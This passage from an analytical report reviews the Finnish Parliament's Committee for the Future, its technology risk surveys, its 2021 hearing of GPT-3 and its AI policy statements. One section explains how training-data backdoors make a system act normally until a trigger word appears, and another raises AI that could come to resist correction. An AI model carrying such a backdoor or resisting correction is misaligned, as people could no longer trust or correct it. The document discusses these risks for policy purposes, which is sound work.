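| Spaces and structures | Faults in networked systems that nobody can trace | Interfaces that can cut off one part from the rest |
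| Virtual identities | Permanent records and surveillance | None |

The entry on commodity transport has the survey's clearest rule about extreme risk. If robots handle most logistics, the authors wrote, no single chain of events may be able to damage the central functions of society: "Only local risks are acceptable." The rule is sensible because it limits how far damage can spread when something goes wrong, so nobody needs to know in advance whether the cause will be a software update, a hostile state or a solar storm. The authors applied the same idea to buildings, calling for interfaces that can separate one technology from the rest of the system. But they did not test all hundred technologies against the rule. Cloud computing, for instance, got its four stars because so many parts of society can use it, which is also why a failure there could spread so widely.

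The most serious danger in the survey appears under national defence. Linturi and colleagues saw "new robotized biological and chemical weapons of mass destruction in sight", capable of precision strikes. They listed autonomous drones, robot insects, laser cannons, machines that write DNA and cyber war among the developments that made the old means of defence insufficient. They were right about drones, which have become one of the main weapons on both sides of the war in Ukraine. Nobody is known to have used a robotic biological weapon, but the warning could still prove right, because one could remain unused for decades and then kill a great many people in a week.

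The survey names the weapons but does not say who might build them, which step is the hardest, or how many people they could kill. Its remedies are international cooperation, monitoring of communications networks, and attention to unusual behaviour and purchases. The last could help against someone collecting the ingredients for a weapon. Under legal barriers, the survey says only that the new threats require thorough thinking about the nature and means of defence.

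The descriptions of biotechnology are mostly about medicine. In the entry on drugs from genetically modified organisms, the section on uses in 2030 mentions geneticist Craig Venter's idea for a converter attached to a computer, which would receive DNA sequences over the internet and make proteins, viruses and even living cells from them. The entry presents this as a step towards better treatment. It does not discuss what would happen if somebody sent the machine the sequence of a dangerous virus, although the chapter on defence treats DNA-writing machines as a military problem. The discussion of food focuses more on concern about the public's fear of genetic modification than on concern about the modified organisms. The hope was that zinc-finger nucleases, an early gene-editing tool, would allow a fairer comparison between modified and conventional crops.

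Surveillance appears both as a danger and as a solution. The chapter on virtual identities warns of systems with an "eternal memory", of companies and others who control the flow of information, and of citizens who adapt to power without noticing. It also refers to the 2013 leaks about American and British mass surveillance. Yet the chapter on defence recommends listening to network traffic and tracking what people buy. Both positions may be reasonable, since a government could monitor purchases of dangerous chemicals without keeping a permanent file on everyone, but neither chapter discusses where to set the limit.

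The same chapter on identities is very optimistic about openness. It says that social media makes people stand behind their words, which increases trust, and that a person who stays off it seems "somewhat suspicious and abnormal". The chapter presents this as a description of the new way of life, though many readers would count it among the threats.

The 2013 entry on face recognition lists uses in social networks, security, entertainment and trade, but leaves out the dangers. It forecast that by 2030 a device like a mobile phone might commonly identify a person from a photograph, and that software might even suggest a face from the DNA in a single cell. The forecast about photographs was good, and the technology arrived early. By early 2020 the American company Clearview AI was selling police forces a search engine for faces, built from pictures on the internet. Facebook, whose plans the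 entry describes, closed its own recognition system in 2021 after years of disputes over privacy, and the European Union has since banned the untargeted collection of facial images for such databases. Because the entry left out the dangers, it did not prepare readers for the argument about who should be allowed to use the technology.

None of the twenty accounts of threats mentions machines that exceed human ability or that people can no longer control. The closest are fears that people would become unable to function without technology and that faults in complex networks would be hard to trace. This omission was not unusual in 2013, when few parliaments had discussed the subject. But it means the survey, which put big data first, contains no early warning about the kind of AI that grew out of big data.

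### Whether a danger changed anything

Nothing indicates that these dangers raised or lowered any technology's place on the 2013 list. Laser weapons and cyber insects had one star, but so did synthetic cartilage and portable magnetic scanners. The technologies' breadth and maturity are enough to explain all four ratings.

Since the method gives no negative points, a military use could only raise a technology's score. Thirteen of the first seventeen entries, from speech translation to drugs from genetically modified organisms, list national defence and antiterrorism among the networks the technology affects.

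The descriptions of single technologies also had no fixed place for warnings. Each had a summary, links, recent inventions, uses in 2030, market development and a list of the networks affected. Some still included doubts, such as the possible link between anti-ageing drugs and cancer. But a reader who went straight to a technology in the ranking could easily miss a threat described fifty pages earlier, under one of those networks.

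Linturi and colleagues expected dementia patients to accept attempts at a cure that carried a high risk of death, as some cancer patients do, and wrote that the law would have to change to allow this. They also warned that such a change might lead to an uncontrollable increase in euthanasia. They did not suggest any safeguard, such as a second medical opinion or consent given while the patient is still well, and they did not say whether the danger was a reason not to change the law.

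In his preface, Vähämäki wrote that the policy recommendations in the Finnish edition supported economic and export growth, and he advised impatient readers to go straight to them. The English edition replaced these recommendations with a discussion of how other countries could benefit from the method. The committee itself was to make the more important recommendations on foresight later, in its answer to the government's Report on the Future.

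By 2016 the survey had apparently begun to influence policy. Linturi reported that many little-known subjects in it had since advanced in government, and that some had led to regulatory changes that opened new markets. He was describing the effect of his own work and gave no examples in that passage, but his account shows what he counted as success. In the foreword to the same review, Vähämäki took a slightly broader view, writing that society would have to both dissolve and adjust its norms to adopt a new technology, and that a future database could show decision-makers the threats as well as the opportunities.

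### A hundred laws and two hundred professions

The 2018 survey went further into policy. Vähämäki introduced it as "perhaps the most important book ever written about radical technologies". Besides the list of technologies, Vähämäki asked Linturi and Kuusi for a hundred legislative objectives that would make the technologies easier to adopt. The survey was also meant to identify a hundred new professions, so that Finland could prepare the right skills, and Linturi and Kuusi found two hundred.

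Linturi and Kuusi dropped the part of the first survey that dealt with export customers. Instead, they consulted experts from trade unions, ministries and research institutes, who assessed what the technologies would mean for each network. Linturi and Kuusi then listed the laws and professions for each network. The committee included these lists in a statement of its own, which gave them more weight than most of the survey's contents.

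The change made the survey more useful to Parliament. A member who reads that driverless cars have 670 points still has to work out what to do, while a legislative objective can go to a ministry. The change also made the survey more relevant to people likely to lose their work, since the unions had a say and the results included new professions.

But the objective was to streamline adoption. The 2013 survey had treated the law in much the same way, discussing it under the heading of barriers. It noted, for instance, that Finnish law restricted driverless cars and that the rules for taxis and rental cars did not fit shared vehicles. In the same passage, however, it made a good safety proposal, which was to place liability for accidents on whoever is best able to prevent them, so that they have a reason to do so. Such a law can make adoption easier and safer, because manufacturers know what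 they are responsible for and buyers are more willing to trust the product.

The approach works less well for technologies where a single mistake could cause very large or permanent harm. Liability does little to deter a company from causing damage far greater than it could pay for, and nothing to deter a terrorist. The useful laws for these technologies often slow adoption, for example by requiring a licence to run a certain kind of laboratory, requiring checks on who orders DNA, or banning a weapon. A search for laws that streamline adoption is unlikely to find many of these.

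Vähämäki called the method a systematic way of asking questions and wrote that the right questions often bring the right answers. In 2018 he asked three questions: which technologies are the most promising, which laws would help them, and which professions they would create. He could have added a fourth, about the hundred worst things that could go wrong. Experts were already taking part, and the survey already described threats in prose for each network. A list would have required its authors to compare those threats with each other, as they had compared the technologies.

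### The studies of 2020 and 2021

In 2020 the committee applied the method to narrower subjects. One study covered advances in genetic engineering from 2018 to 2020 in different areas of application. Another, *Pandemiateknologiat* ("pandemic technologies"), examined how technology had helped fight COVID-19 and how the pandemic had affected the development of technology. These descriptions come from the committee's foreword to Linturi's 2021 study of sustainable development.

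Both questions about the pandemic were worth asking, because the first survey had expected home tests and remote work to spread slowly, and the crisis showed how quickly people could adopt them when they had to. But these questions concern an outbreak that has already begun. Assessing how likely the next pandemic is, and whether someone could engineer it, requires different experts and sources. News about vaccines and tests shows how well a society responds, but judging the risk of an engineered virus requires knowing how many people have the skills to make one, whether companies check the DNA that customers order, and how often laboratories have accidents.

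The subtitle of Linturi's 2021 study includes threats as well as opportunities, but the study deliberately starts from a favourable assumption. According to the committee, it explores what the world could be like if people used the new technologies together in the most sustainable way possible. This can show what technology could contribute, but it gives little information about what will happen if governments and companies use them carelessly.

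The study gives each of the 2018 survey's twenty transformations a comparison figure for how widely it could help with the United Nations' 17 goals. A selection:

| Transformation | Figure |
|---|---|
| Independent learning, with AI to verify skills | 4.18 |
| Cheap solar energy and decentralised storage | 3.88 |
| Information from personal measurements, crowds and AI | 3.88 |
| Cities that grow their own food | 3.76 |
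| Robots and AI in work and services | 3.18 |
| Individual and crowdsourced security | 2.82 |
| Self-sufficiency, sharing and micro-entrepreneurs | 1.35 |
| Robotic and virtual experiences | 1.12 |

Every figure in the full list of twenty is a whole number divided by 17, so the figures are almost certainly averages over the 17 goals. Such an average can hide severe harm to one goal. Suppose a technology scored 4 on sixteen goals but minus 10 on the climate goal because it did so much damage. (These scores are invented, and the real scale may not go that low.) Its scores would add up to 54 and average 3.18, the same as for robots and AI in work and services. The average would not depend on whether the damage was permanent.

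The study also gives each goal a figure reflecting how many different kinds of technology could help with it. The goals of ending poverty and of promoting growth and decent work have the highest figures, at 3.9 each. Climate action has 2.2 and health 2.1. The committee warns that the energy goal has a rather low figure, even though renewable sources are developing fast, because few other kinds of technology support it.

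The same warning applies to the climate. Greenhouse gas emissions have to fall, and it doesn't matter whether two technologies or twenty reduce them. The study's examples for this goal are substantial, including cheap solar power with local storage, electric transport as a service, and indoor farms and cultured meat that would allow farmland to return to its natural state. If these worked on a large scale, they could do more to prevent irreversible damage than a long list of smaller inventions, but the figure would not show this.

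The committee's foreword names one threat, which comes from the shift towards self-sufficiency and micro-entrepreneurship. It calls this shift the most controversial of the twenty for sustainable development. Cheap solar panels, 3D printers and small robots could help people in poor regions make a living, and the study judges the net effect on poverty to be positive. But people who no longer depend on employers, the financial system or a tax-funded safety net have less reason to care about common rules, or about whether nature can recover outside their own surroundings. The committee adds that the world can hardly achieve sustainable development without a broad commitment to the necessary decisions.

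This danger would be hard to find by scoring technologies one at a time, because a solar panel on a farm or a printer in a village workshop harms no one. The harm would come if hundreds of millions of people could manage without a functioning state and stopped supporting one, just when countries needed to agree on emissions, fishing or the protection of forests. The 2021 study could identify this danger because it covered what might go wrong with each goal as well as what might help. Even so, the figure for the shift is a positive 1.35, the same as for technical aids for people with disabilities.

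## The 2021 hearing of GPT-3 and the 2022 report on artificial intelligence

In spring 2021 the Committee for the Future asked the language model GPT-3 about poverty, unemployment and education. The American company OpenAI had introduced the model the year before. The committee was preparing a statement on how the European Union should anticipate long-term change. It then asked nineteen researchers and Risto Linturi to write a book about AI, and used their drafts as evidence for a statement on the EU's proposed AI Act. The committee finished the book about nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it records what Finnish researchers and politicians expected of AI just before most people first used a language model.

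### Muskie and Saara

The committee became interested in GPT-3 during hearings on Finnish foreign and security policy, when experts explained that programs based on it could already write plausible text and conversation in several languages. Such a program might soon hold millions of conversations at once on social media with people who did not realise they were talking to a machine. The committee asked Linturi to arrange a demonstration.

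For the meeting, the committee's experts created two characters, Muskie and Saara, as a press release, Eduskunta's *Committee for the Future heard AI probably as the first parliamentary committee* (2021), explains. They did this by describing in ordinary language what kind of person the program should be. The committee gives the details in its foreword to the book, Ailisto, Myllymäki and colleagues' *Tekoälyratkaisut tänään ja tulevaisuudessa* (2022), whose title means "AI solutions today and in the future". One character was an expert who stressed sustainable development, and the other was an entrepreneur excited about the possibilities of technology. (Muskie was presumably the entrepreneur, with a name borrowed from Elon Musk.)

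The book's appendices reproduce the conversations word for word. Practice conversations come first, then questions that members had sent in advance, and then the exchange in the meeting itself. The organisers therefore had a good idea of how the characters would behave before the members met them.

The committee met online. GPT-3 had no speech recognition, so it took part only in writing. Members asked their questions aloud at first and later in a chat, and the committee's experts typed them onto a shared screen. Members read the answers, discussed them over the audio link and asked follow-up questions. A human witness would have begun with a short presentation, but Muskie and Saara gave none.

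Most of the questions concerned the United Nations' sustainable development goals, on which the committee was also preparing a report. Members asked about the causes of poverty, about unemployment and education, and about what technology could do for poor people. One of GPT-3's answers mentioned Finland's opportunities in regional "Talent Hubs". The two characters drew on the same source material but gave very different answers. The discussion ended with the question of whether technologies such as AI were an opportunity or a threat.

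The chair, Joakim Strand of the Swedish People's Party, called the hearing one of the most interesting meetings ever and believed he spoke for the whole committee. The committee announced that it was probably the first in any parliament to hear an AI. It wanted to find out whether AI could supply views, arguments and counterarguments as human experts do, and planned to commission a report written entirely by AI. It said the meeting was meant to illustrate how AI handles difficult questions, not to obtain the best possible answers.

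### What such a hearing can show

Half a year later, one of the committee's own experts explained why it should not treat GPT-3 as a witness. Teemu Roos, in *Tekoälystä ymmärrettävää*, a paper from October 2021, included a box with the title "Why AI is not an expert". Roos, a professor at the University of Helsinki, described how a language model produces text:

1. A learning algorithm goes through an enormous amount of text from the internet and produces a model that predicts the next word.
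2. Given the beginning of a text, the model assigns a probability to each word that could follow. After the Finnish for "artificial intelligence refers to systems", for example, the likeliest words are those for "in which" and "that".
3. The program picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the text is long enough.

The description of Muskie or Saara was just more text at the beginning of the prompt. Optimistic words about innovation are more likely to follow a passage about an entrepreneur who loves technology, and words about emissions and inequality are more likely to follow one about a sustainability expert.

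The hearing was a good way to show members that a short description could change GPT-3's advice. They also saw a machine hold a conversation about politics more than a year before ChatGPT was released. The effect of the description matters more for a parliament, because a company or a government could write one for a chatbot and never show it to users.

The committee went too far, though, when it concluded in the foreword that the answers depend entirely on the values that somebody has programmed into the AI. They also depend on the training data, the wording of the question and chance. If the model had a 90 per cent chance, at each step, of picking the same word as in an earlier run, it would repeat a fifty-word answer exactly only about once in two hundred runs. The organisers could have separated the effect of the character from chance by putting each question twenty times to Muskie, twenty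 times to Saara and twenty times to GPT-3 without any character, but nothing in the committee's account suggests that they did.

Agreement between the characters would also have meant little. If two human experts with different politics agree on the causes of poverty, that is some evidence that they are right. But Muskie and Saara came from the same model and training data, so both could easily repeat a false belief that was common on the internet. Their answers about the dangers of AI were no evidence about those dangers either, because an entrepreneur character will tend to produce cheerful text about AI whether or not AI is safe.

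Roos named two basic problems with models like GPT-3. The first was that they contained only statistics on which words occur together, so their texts had logical gaps and contradictions, and their claims were often wrong and hard to check. The second was that nobody had gone through the training data carefully enough, and some of it was clearly racist. He considered it questionable to use such models to support political decisions. Elsewhere in the paper he mentioned "utopian (or dystopian)" proposals to give AI the role of politicians or of the experts who inform them, and his footnote for the experts cited the committee's own press release. The committee nevertheless published his box in the same book as Linturi's report on the experiment.

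Roos was right about GPT-3, which often made things up. His argument from word statistics is weaker as a prediction about language models in general. A model that predicts the next word in a chemistry textbook will do better if it has learned some chemistry. Later models that also write word by word can produce working software and solve hard mathematical problems. The better reasons not to treat Muskie and Saara as witnesses were that GPT-3 made many mistakes and that nobody was answerable for them. Members can ask a professor for the source of a claim, and a professor who misleads Parliament risks damaging their reputation.

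### What reached the statement on foresight

The Committee for the Future adopted its statement on 5 May 2021. The *Statement of the Committee TuVL 3/2021 vp* (2021) lists nine people the committee heard, including Linturi and Eero Paloheimo, who had lobbied for the committee's creation in the 1990s. GPT-3 is not listed, but the committee later writes that it "consulted" the program, putting the word in quotation marks, and that the experiment showed how different AI profiles can argue like people with different attitudes. The statement includes none of GPT-3's answers about poverty or education.

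The hearing did help to give AI its own section in the statement. The experts saw five ways in which AI could help people anticipate the future:

- searching large collections, such as patent databases, for early signs of change;
- sorting and grouping these signs;
- condensing the many possible combinations of trends into a few scenarios;
- monitoring whether the world is moving towards a given scenario;
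- suggesting unexpected connections that give human experts new ideas.

The last of these turns GPT-3's main weakness into an advantage. The committee wrote that AI does not understand the text it produces and can therefore combine things in ways that surprise people, who easily get stuck in familiar patterns. Brainstorming is a reasonable use for an unreliable program, because a bad idea does little harm as long as somebody checks it afterwards. It is also more modest than the plan to have AI write a report.

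The committee repeated the warning about millions of simultaneous conversations and wrote that the threats of AI needed further discussion. But all three of its positions on AI were about using it more. It held that Finland had the skills to help develop European methods, that the development of algorithms should benefit from European cooperation, and that the EU should start a broad programme on AI for foresight. It proposed nothing to limit or measure the use of chatbots for political manipulation.

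Another part of the statement gives reason to doubt that better tools for finding early signs would help much against a catastrophe. In 2020 the committee had commissioned a study of how well earlier foresight reports had anticipated events such as pandemics and large data breaches. The study found that the reports had covered these risks quite well, but that the information had not reached the people who could use it, or had not led to action. A program that finds more early signs does not address the main problem the study found. The committee's other proposals were closer to it. The committee wanted somebody to publish a yearly summary of the world's foresight reports, and it wanted officials who assess the effects of new laws to check whether they had used what was already known about the future.

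### Twenty authors on the eve of ChatGPT

After the experiment, the committee decided it needed a broad overview of AI in plain language. All 17 members signed the report's foreword on 16 February 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November that year.

The first part of the book has eighteen chapters by nineteen researchers. After an introduction, six chapters cover what AI can do, such as perceive its surroundings, move, converse and learn. The next five cover useful applications, including health care, science and helping people at risk of social exclusion, and the last six cover responsible and safe use. The committee asked each author to explain a field, describe how AI could change society from the perspective of that field, and finish with messages for decision-makers and citizens. The second part has two chapters by Linturi on the GPT-3 experiment. None of the twenty chapters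 is mainly about weapons or AI that exceeds human ability.

The researchers had different views on where the field was going. Joni-Kristian Kämäräinen, a professor at Tampere University, wrote that since 2012 every branch of AI research had moved to convolutional networks, a design that had proved very good at recognising images. He compared them to the ring that rules all the others in *The Lord of the Rings*. GPT-3, however, is a transformer, a different design that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. Sasu Tarkoma of the University of Helsinki saw no fundamental change in AI methods, either past or upcoming.

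Other experts' predictions were closer to what happened. While the report was being written, five EU matters on AI and data arrived in Parliament, and the committee asked for permission to use the draft chapters as evidence on them. The resulting statement, Tulevaisuusvaliokunta's *Valiokunnan lausunto TuVL 9/2021 vp* (2021), summarises this evidence and some additional submissions, mostly without naming the experts. One expert expected language and robotics to be the next large areas of growth. Another already used AI to prepare presentations, discussing the audience's needs with it beforehand, and expected that anyone would soon be able to do the same.

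### General and superhuman AI

Heikki Ailisto of VTT, Finland's technical research centre, and Petri Myllymäki of the University of Helsinki wrote the introduction to the book. They mention that some people see AI as a fundamental threat to humanity and give several reasons for thinking this danger remote. Weak, or narrow, AI carries out one limited task, and they describe strong, or general, AI as a long-term goal. Experts disagree widely about when anyone will build it, if ever. Ailisto and Myllymäki considered it very unlikely that a strong AI capable of threatening people could arise by accident and expected AI systems to stay narrow far into the future.

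Their main example is the board game Go. A program can choose moves so well that an amateur who follows them beats the best professional. But the program cannot move the pieces or see the board, does not know that it is playing a game, and cannot play any other game, let alone drive a car. They argued that making neural networks larger would improve them at narrow tasks without leading directly to more general AI. It would also make existing problems worse, because larger networks are harder to explain, favour the companies that have collected the most data, and take more energy to train.

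The second part of the book contains a counterexample, GPT-3. Nobody had trained it specifically to act as a sustainability expert or an entrepreneur, or to answer questions from Finnish politicians, but a short description was enough to make it do all three, though not well. Half a year after questioning GPT-3, in the statement that drew on these chapters, the committee defined general AI as a system that people can apply to many different problems and wrote that this was not yet possible. One expert did point the committee to a new article by David Silver and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind, which proposed that a program could reach general intelligence by learning from rewards.

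The forecast that AI would stay narrow for a long time has turned out wrong. Companies made language models larger, trained them further and connected them to other software, and a single model can now write programs, interpret images and work through mathematical proofs. Ailisto and Myllymäki were right that larger networks are harder to explain and give an advantage to companies with a lot of data and computing power.

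The argument also relies too much on the words "by accident". OpenAI and DeepMind were trying to build general AI on purpose, so accidental discovery was never the main issue. A company could build such a system deliberately and still unintentionally give it goals that lead it to resist correction. The introduction does not discuss this possibility. It recommends online courses, which it says can help dispel some fears familiar from science fiction and temper the highest hopes.

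### Losing control to careless systems

An expert on the social side of AI told the committee that the greatest threat was a society full of carelessly designed systems, rather than machines much cleverer and wiser than humans coming to rule our lives. These systems would run on poor data, and their own users would not understand them. People would live at their mercy, with nobody in control.

The cause described in this warning is plausible. A town might use one program to rank applicants for housing, another to allocate care for the elderly and a third to detect fraud. Each would probably save money, and nobody would have decided to hand power to machines. But after ten years the officials who used to make these decisions would have retired, and their successors might be unable to explain why a family had lost its benefits. The harm could be very large, but a country could repair it with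 enough money and effort, as long as people kept the authority to switch the programs off.

The expert presented the two dangers as alternatives, though the first can contribute to the second. An institution that cannot tell why its current software makes a decision is unlikely to notice when a much more capable system starts to pursue the wrong goal.

The most technical warning came from the committee's expert on the security of AI systems, a subject Antti Honkela covers in the book. The expert explained that a developer or an attacker can tamper with the training data to build a "back door" into a system, which then works normally until it receives a certain signal. For instance, a program that handles applications might approve every application that contains a particular harmless-looking word. Researchers had also made stickers for road signs that hardly bother a human driver but cause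 a recognition system to mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign.

Nobody can verify by examining a finished system that it works correctly in every situation or contains no back door, so the expert recommended checking how the developers built it. This advice also applies to much more powerful systems, since a model that behaves well in every test may still behave badly in a situation that nobody tested. For similar reasons, several other experts wanted the law to require a careful, documented development process.

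### Who would hold the power

Most of the researchers agreed that the concentration of power was a problem. Kämäräinen said the best research had moved to companies such as Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Baidu and Huawei, because good data mattered more than clever methods and only companies could afford to collect and label it. Tesla's head of AI said the team there spent 75 per cent of its time on this work. A single company could publish as many scientific articles as a large country, and so influence which problems researchers treated as important. Finnish researchers also had trouble getting graphics processors, because of a chip shortage and their dependence on one supplier, Nvidia. The committee also heard a warning that global platforms might become political powers alongside states.

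The experts disagreed about the remedy. Kämäräinen thought Europe had been naive and wanted it to protect its data with more effective and more selfish decisions. One submission proposed that the EU demand the break-up of the largest companies, so that Google's search engine, for example, would have to serve all businesses on the same terms. If that failed, Europe could build giants of its own or copy OpenAI, which the submission described as a company working for the common good. Another expert warned that strict European rules would mostly hold back European companies and leave the market to the large foreign ones. Most of the others took no direct position on the giants and put their hopes in common standards and Europe's reputation for responsible technology.

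The committee repeated the OpenAI suggestion and described OpenAI as a decentralised, user-driven ecosystem. This was a poor description even in 2021, because OpenAI had already set up a profit-making arm and given Microsoft an exclusive licence to GPT-3, and outside users could reach the model only through a service that OpenAI controlled. In 2018 the committee had said that public bodies must not depend on opaque AI bought from elsewhere. Its own experiment, although only a test, gave members a chance to see how hard it would be to avoid such dependence.

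Linturi examines the same question from the user's side in his chapters. The English summary, Ailisto, Myllymäki and colleagues' *AI solutions now and in the future* (2022), describes how he presents AI as "support intelligence", reports on the experiment and ends with the threats and opportunities of AI. The committee also heard Linturi in person on the AI Act. An unnamed expert at that hearing, probably Linturi, argued for such assistants. The expert said the proposed law treated citizens as consumers of organisations' services and overlooked AI as a source of equal opportunity. In the expert's view, an assistant could broaden people's views, teach them skills and help them think more coherently. The expert expected those who refused its help to fall behind, and therefore argued that everyone should have a right to a personal assistant in their own language.

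The expert warned that companies or the state could use these assistants to steer the public, and said the assistants should follow their users wherever possible. This was a good forecast of how people would soon use ChatGPT and of the later dispute over whose interests chatbots serve. But the same evidence included a proposal to exempt conversational AI from the planned ban on harmful subliminal manipulation, even when its speech was manipulative, provided that users clearly knew about it or had chosen this kind of conversation. The purpose was to allow AI coaching in fields such as sport, sales, politics and religion. Consent offers weak protection here, since people who know that a chatbot may manipulate them can still fail to notice when it does.

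### The statement on the EU's AI Act

The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal classified AI systems by purpose as prohibited, high-risk, low-risk or minimal-risk. The same technology could therefore be legal for one purpose and illegal for another. The committee adopted its statement on 12 November 2021 and sent it to the Grand Committee, which handles EU matters in the Finnish Parliament.

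Many experts saw a need for regulation but disliked parts of the proposal. Roos opposed a separate law for AI because nobody can define AI precisely. A thermostat measures its surroundings and acts to reach a goal, so it could count as AI under the Commission's earlier definition. Companies might also avoid the law by choosing methods that fell outside the definition. But he thought it was probably too late to stop the law, and he asked Parliament to hear independent researchers as well as companies with money at stake.

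Another objection concerned sorting systems by purpose. A company might use AI to predict when trains will arrive, purely for information. A driverless car might then use the same prediction to check that no train is coming at a level crossing, where an error could kill. The company might not know about the car, and so could not tell which group its system belonged to. This problem is much greater for a language model, which has thousands of uses. In the final law of 2024, the EU added duties for the makers of general-purpose models, and stricter ones for the most capable models, whose risks include help with biological weapons and loss of human control. The committee's experts had noticed the problem early, but the committee did not ask for such a rule.

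The committee supported the government's position and stressed points of its own, mostly about opportunities. It considered Europe's inability to produce technology giants a serious problem and quoted at length the figures behind this claim, from the government's technology advisory board. It also wanted Europeans to own and use the data of European users, which might require breaking up companies like Google. Its main proposal was that the EU should put supporting intelligence at the centre of its AI policy. Linturi had promoted this idea in the book, and the committee gave it more prominence than any of the researchers' warnings.

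The statement has one passage on severe risk. In it, the committee repeated the warning about careless systems almost word for word, but left out the comparison with superhuman machines. It also added that control might end up with those who control the algorithms. In February 2022 the committee included the passage in its foreword to the book, which also repeated the threats and policy points with some additions.

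| Warning in the evidence | Committee's positions, November 2021 | Conclusions in the foreword, February 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Careless systems that nobody controls | Yes | Yes |
| Power of the large technology companies | Yes | Yes |
| AI that influences people on social media | Only as part of general cyber and hybrid threats | Yes |
| Hidden back doors in AI systems | No | No |
| Energy used in training | No | No |
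| Autonomous weapons | No | No |
| General or superhuman AI | No | No |

In its statement on foreign and security policy earlier in 2021, the committee listed autonomous weapons among the issues that needed closer analysis, together with biological threats to people, animals and plants and a growing risk of accidents. The foreword quotes this list, but neither the foreword nor the statement on the AI Act provides that analysis. The AI Act was not the obvious place for it, since the proposal excluded military systems, but the book's twenty chapters on AI could have included one on autonomous weapons.

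The committee also added a sentence to the foreword saying that an interface that imitates a person may give a false impression of human-like intelligence, even to people who know they are talking to an AI. The experiment and Roos probably influenced this addition.

The committee did not estimate how likely any of these dangers was, and its advice on regulation mostly favoured speed. It advised lawmakers to be especially careful when regulating something they cannot define. As a warning, it cited the EU's rules on gene technology, which still applied definitions from the early 1990s to gene editing, a technique that did not exist when the law was written. It wanted lawmakers to weigh benefits alongside risks, and it did not want precautionary rules to stop new technology from helping deaf people hear or people with rare diseases recover. It added that anyone who waits until a technology is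 finished and completely safe will lose the lead, and that society will gain more if it learns to tolerate mistakes.

This is good advice for a chatbot that gives the wrong opening hours for a health centre, because somebody can correct the mistake the next day and the developers learn from it, but bad advice where a single mistake could do permanent harm. The committee also asked the EU to assess possible harms systematically and to include an ethical assessment in every technology project. But it did not separate mistakes that a society can correct from those it cannot, so its advice gives lawmakers no reason to treat the most dangerous systems differently.

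## The 2025 and 2026 surveys made with generative AI

After questioning GPT-3 in 2021, the committee planned to commission a report written entirely by AI. The surveys it published in 2025 and 2026 come close to that plan, although people still designed the work. The first is a pilot study of humanoid robots. The second covers a hundred technologies up to 2045, and its evidence is mostly in appendices intended mainly for other AI systems to read.

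### The pilot and its division of labour

The Radical Technology Inquirer requires 2,000 judgements, one for each pairing of a technology with a network. Björkroth, Jussila and colleagues (2025), in *Humanoid robots from now to 2040's*, call this workload the method's greatest difficulty. They tried to reduce it by using a language model for the most laborious step, the search for possible effects. In 2022, two of them, Risto Linturi and Maria Höyssä, had rejected the use of AI for scoring.

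They chose humanoid robots because several companies had already shown capable machines and investors were putting in large sums. According to EPTA's *AI-assisted technology foresight*, a page about the project, the team used ChatGPT with OpenAI's o1 model and a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. A program looks up relevant passages in a set of documents and gives them to the model together with the question, so the model does not have to rely only on what it learned in training. The work had five main steps:

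1. A human analyst searched the web and described the state of the technology. The finished study covers eleven companies, among them Tesla, Boston Dynamics and the Chinese firm Unitree.
2. The analyst took the descriptions of the twenty networks from the 2018 survey and refined them, partly with the model's help, so that the model could work with them.
3. The model compared the robots with the goals and values of each network and listed possible effects, over several rounds.
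4. The model assessed these effects systematically, using rules of thumb.
5. Experts decided which of the results mattered.

The analyst, who knew the source material, looked for prompts that gave credible and acceptable results. This is a sensible way to catch nonsense, but it tests only plausibility, so it will let through false statements that sound reasonable and may exclude true ones that sound absurd. In early 2019, for example, an analyst might well have rejected a prediction that much of Europe would be working from home within about a year.

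The most useful finding by Björkroth and colleagues was that the model answered better when they had it look for links between the robots and a specific goal of a specific network. Open questions drew the likeliest answers, which were already widely known. For instance, an open question about robots and energy might produce an answer about inspecting power lines. Asking how robots could help people who want to be independent of the grid might produce the idea of a robot that maintains solar panels and chops firewood at a remote farm. Björkroth and colleagues concluded that good answers require good questions, and that the results would have been more random without the method's framework.

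They also concluded that the model, when carefully guided, found effects even more comprehensively than experts had in earlier surveys. This is probably true in the sense that the list was longer and covered more subjects, since a model does not tire while working through many networks, but it does not show that the list was better. The people who made the comparison had also designed the method and run the pilot. A stronger test would mix the model's statements with statements from the 2018 workshops and ask outside experts to rate them without knowing which were which.

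The study is 272 pages long, which Björkroth and colleagues attribute partly to the thoroughness of the AI's analysis and partly to their wish to document the process openly. Each of the twenty networks gets six to eight pages, so the length of a chapter doesn't give some idea of how much there was to say, as it usually does in a text by human experts. Energy supply gets slightly more pages than manufacturing, although humanoid robots will surely matter more for manufacturing.

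The committee also sought outside advice on using AI in foresight. An expert from the research centre VTT gave it a statement, Suominen's *Artificial Intelligence in Foresight* (2025), on 26 February 2025, shortly before the team made its last updates to the study. In May, Ville Vähämäki, who chaired the steering group, wrote in the foreword that AI had cut the time needed to map the effects to a fraction, and that it had been a catalyst, not a replacement for people. He proposed using AI to update the whole list of a hundred technologies during 2026.

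### Robots in the 2030s and 2040s

Björkroth and colleagues define a humanoid robot as a machine with hands that walks on two legs, uses tools made for people and works indoors and outdoors. It can take instructions in ordinary speech and use AI to do tasks that nobody programmed in advance. The first models had reached the market by early 2025.

The authors expect the effects on society to appear over 5 to 20 years, or roughly from 2030 to 2045. They say nobody can tell exactly when the robots will start to affect the national economy, security and the environment, but they expect some effects in all three areas during that period. A forecast this broad is hard to get wrong, but it gives a ministry little help in deciding what to do first.

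They are also unsure how far anyone can influence the pace. In the summary, they write that the field as a whole is advancing at an unstoppable speed. A few pages later, they write that regulation, standards, subsidies and taxes can speed the change up or slow it down, and that people may resist robots that look almost but not quite human, especially in care work. The second view is more convincing, because the internet, their own example, was technically mature long before most of the world used it.

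One reason the change could still be fast, according to EPTA, is that when one robot learns a skill by trial and error and uploads it to a network, every other robot on that network gains it too. By contrast, a nurse who learns a better way to lift a patient has to teach colleagues one at a time. The same connection could also spread a fault. A software update that made robots misjudge how hard they were gripping could injure people in thousands of homes on the same day.

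For manufacturing, the model's list includes mass unemployment among less skilled workers, new social classes based on who owns and controls the robots, and the psychological strain of competing with machines. It also includes better products, easier customisation, local economic growth, electronic waste, and the use of robots to make illegal goods. For "remote impact" (acting from a distance), the list includes robots that stand in for an absent person, emotional attachment to such robots, a new insurance market, closer ties with isolated regions, anonymous crime, high-risk military operations and "robot-based terrorist capabilities".

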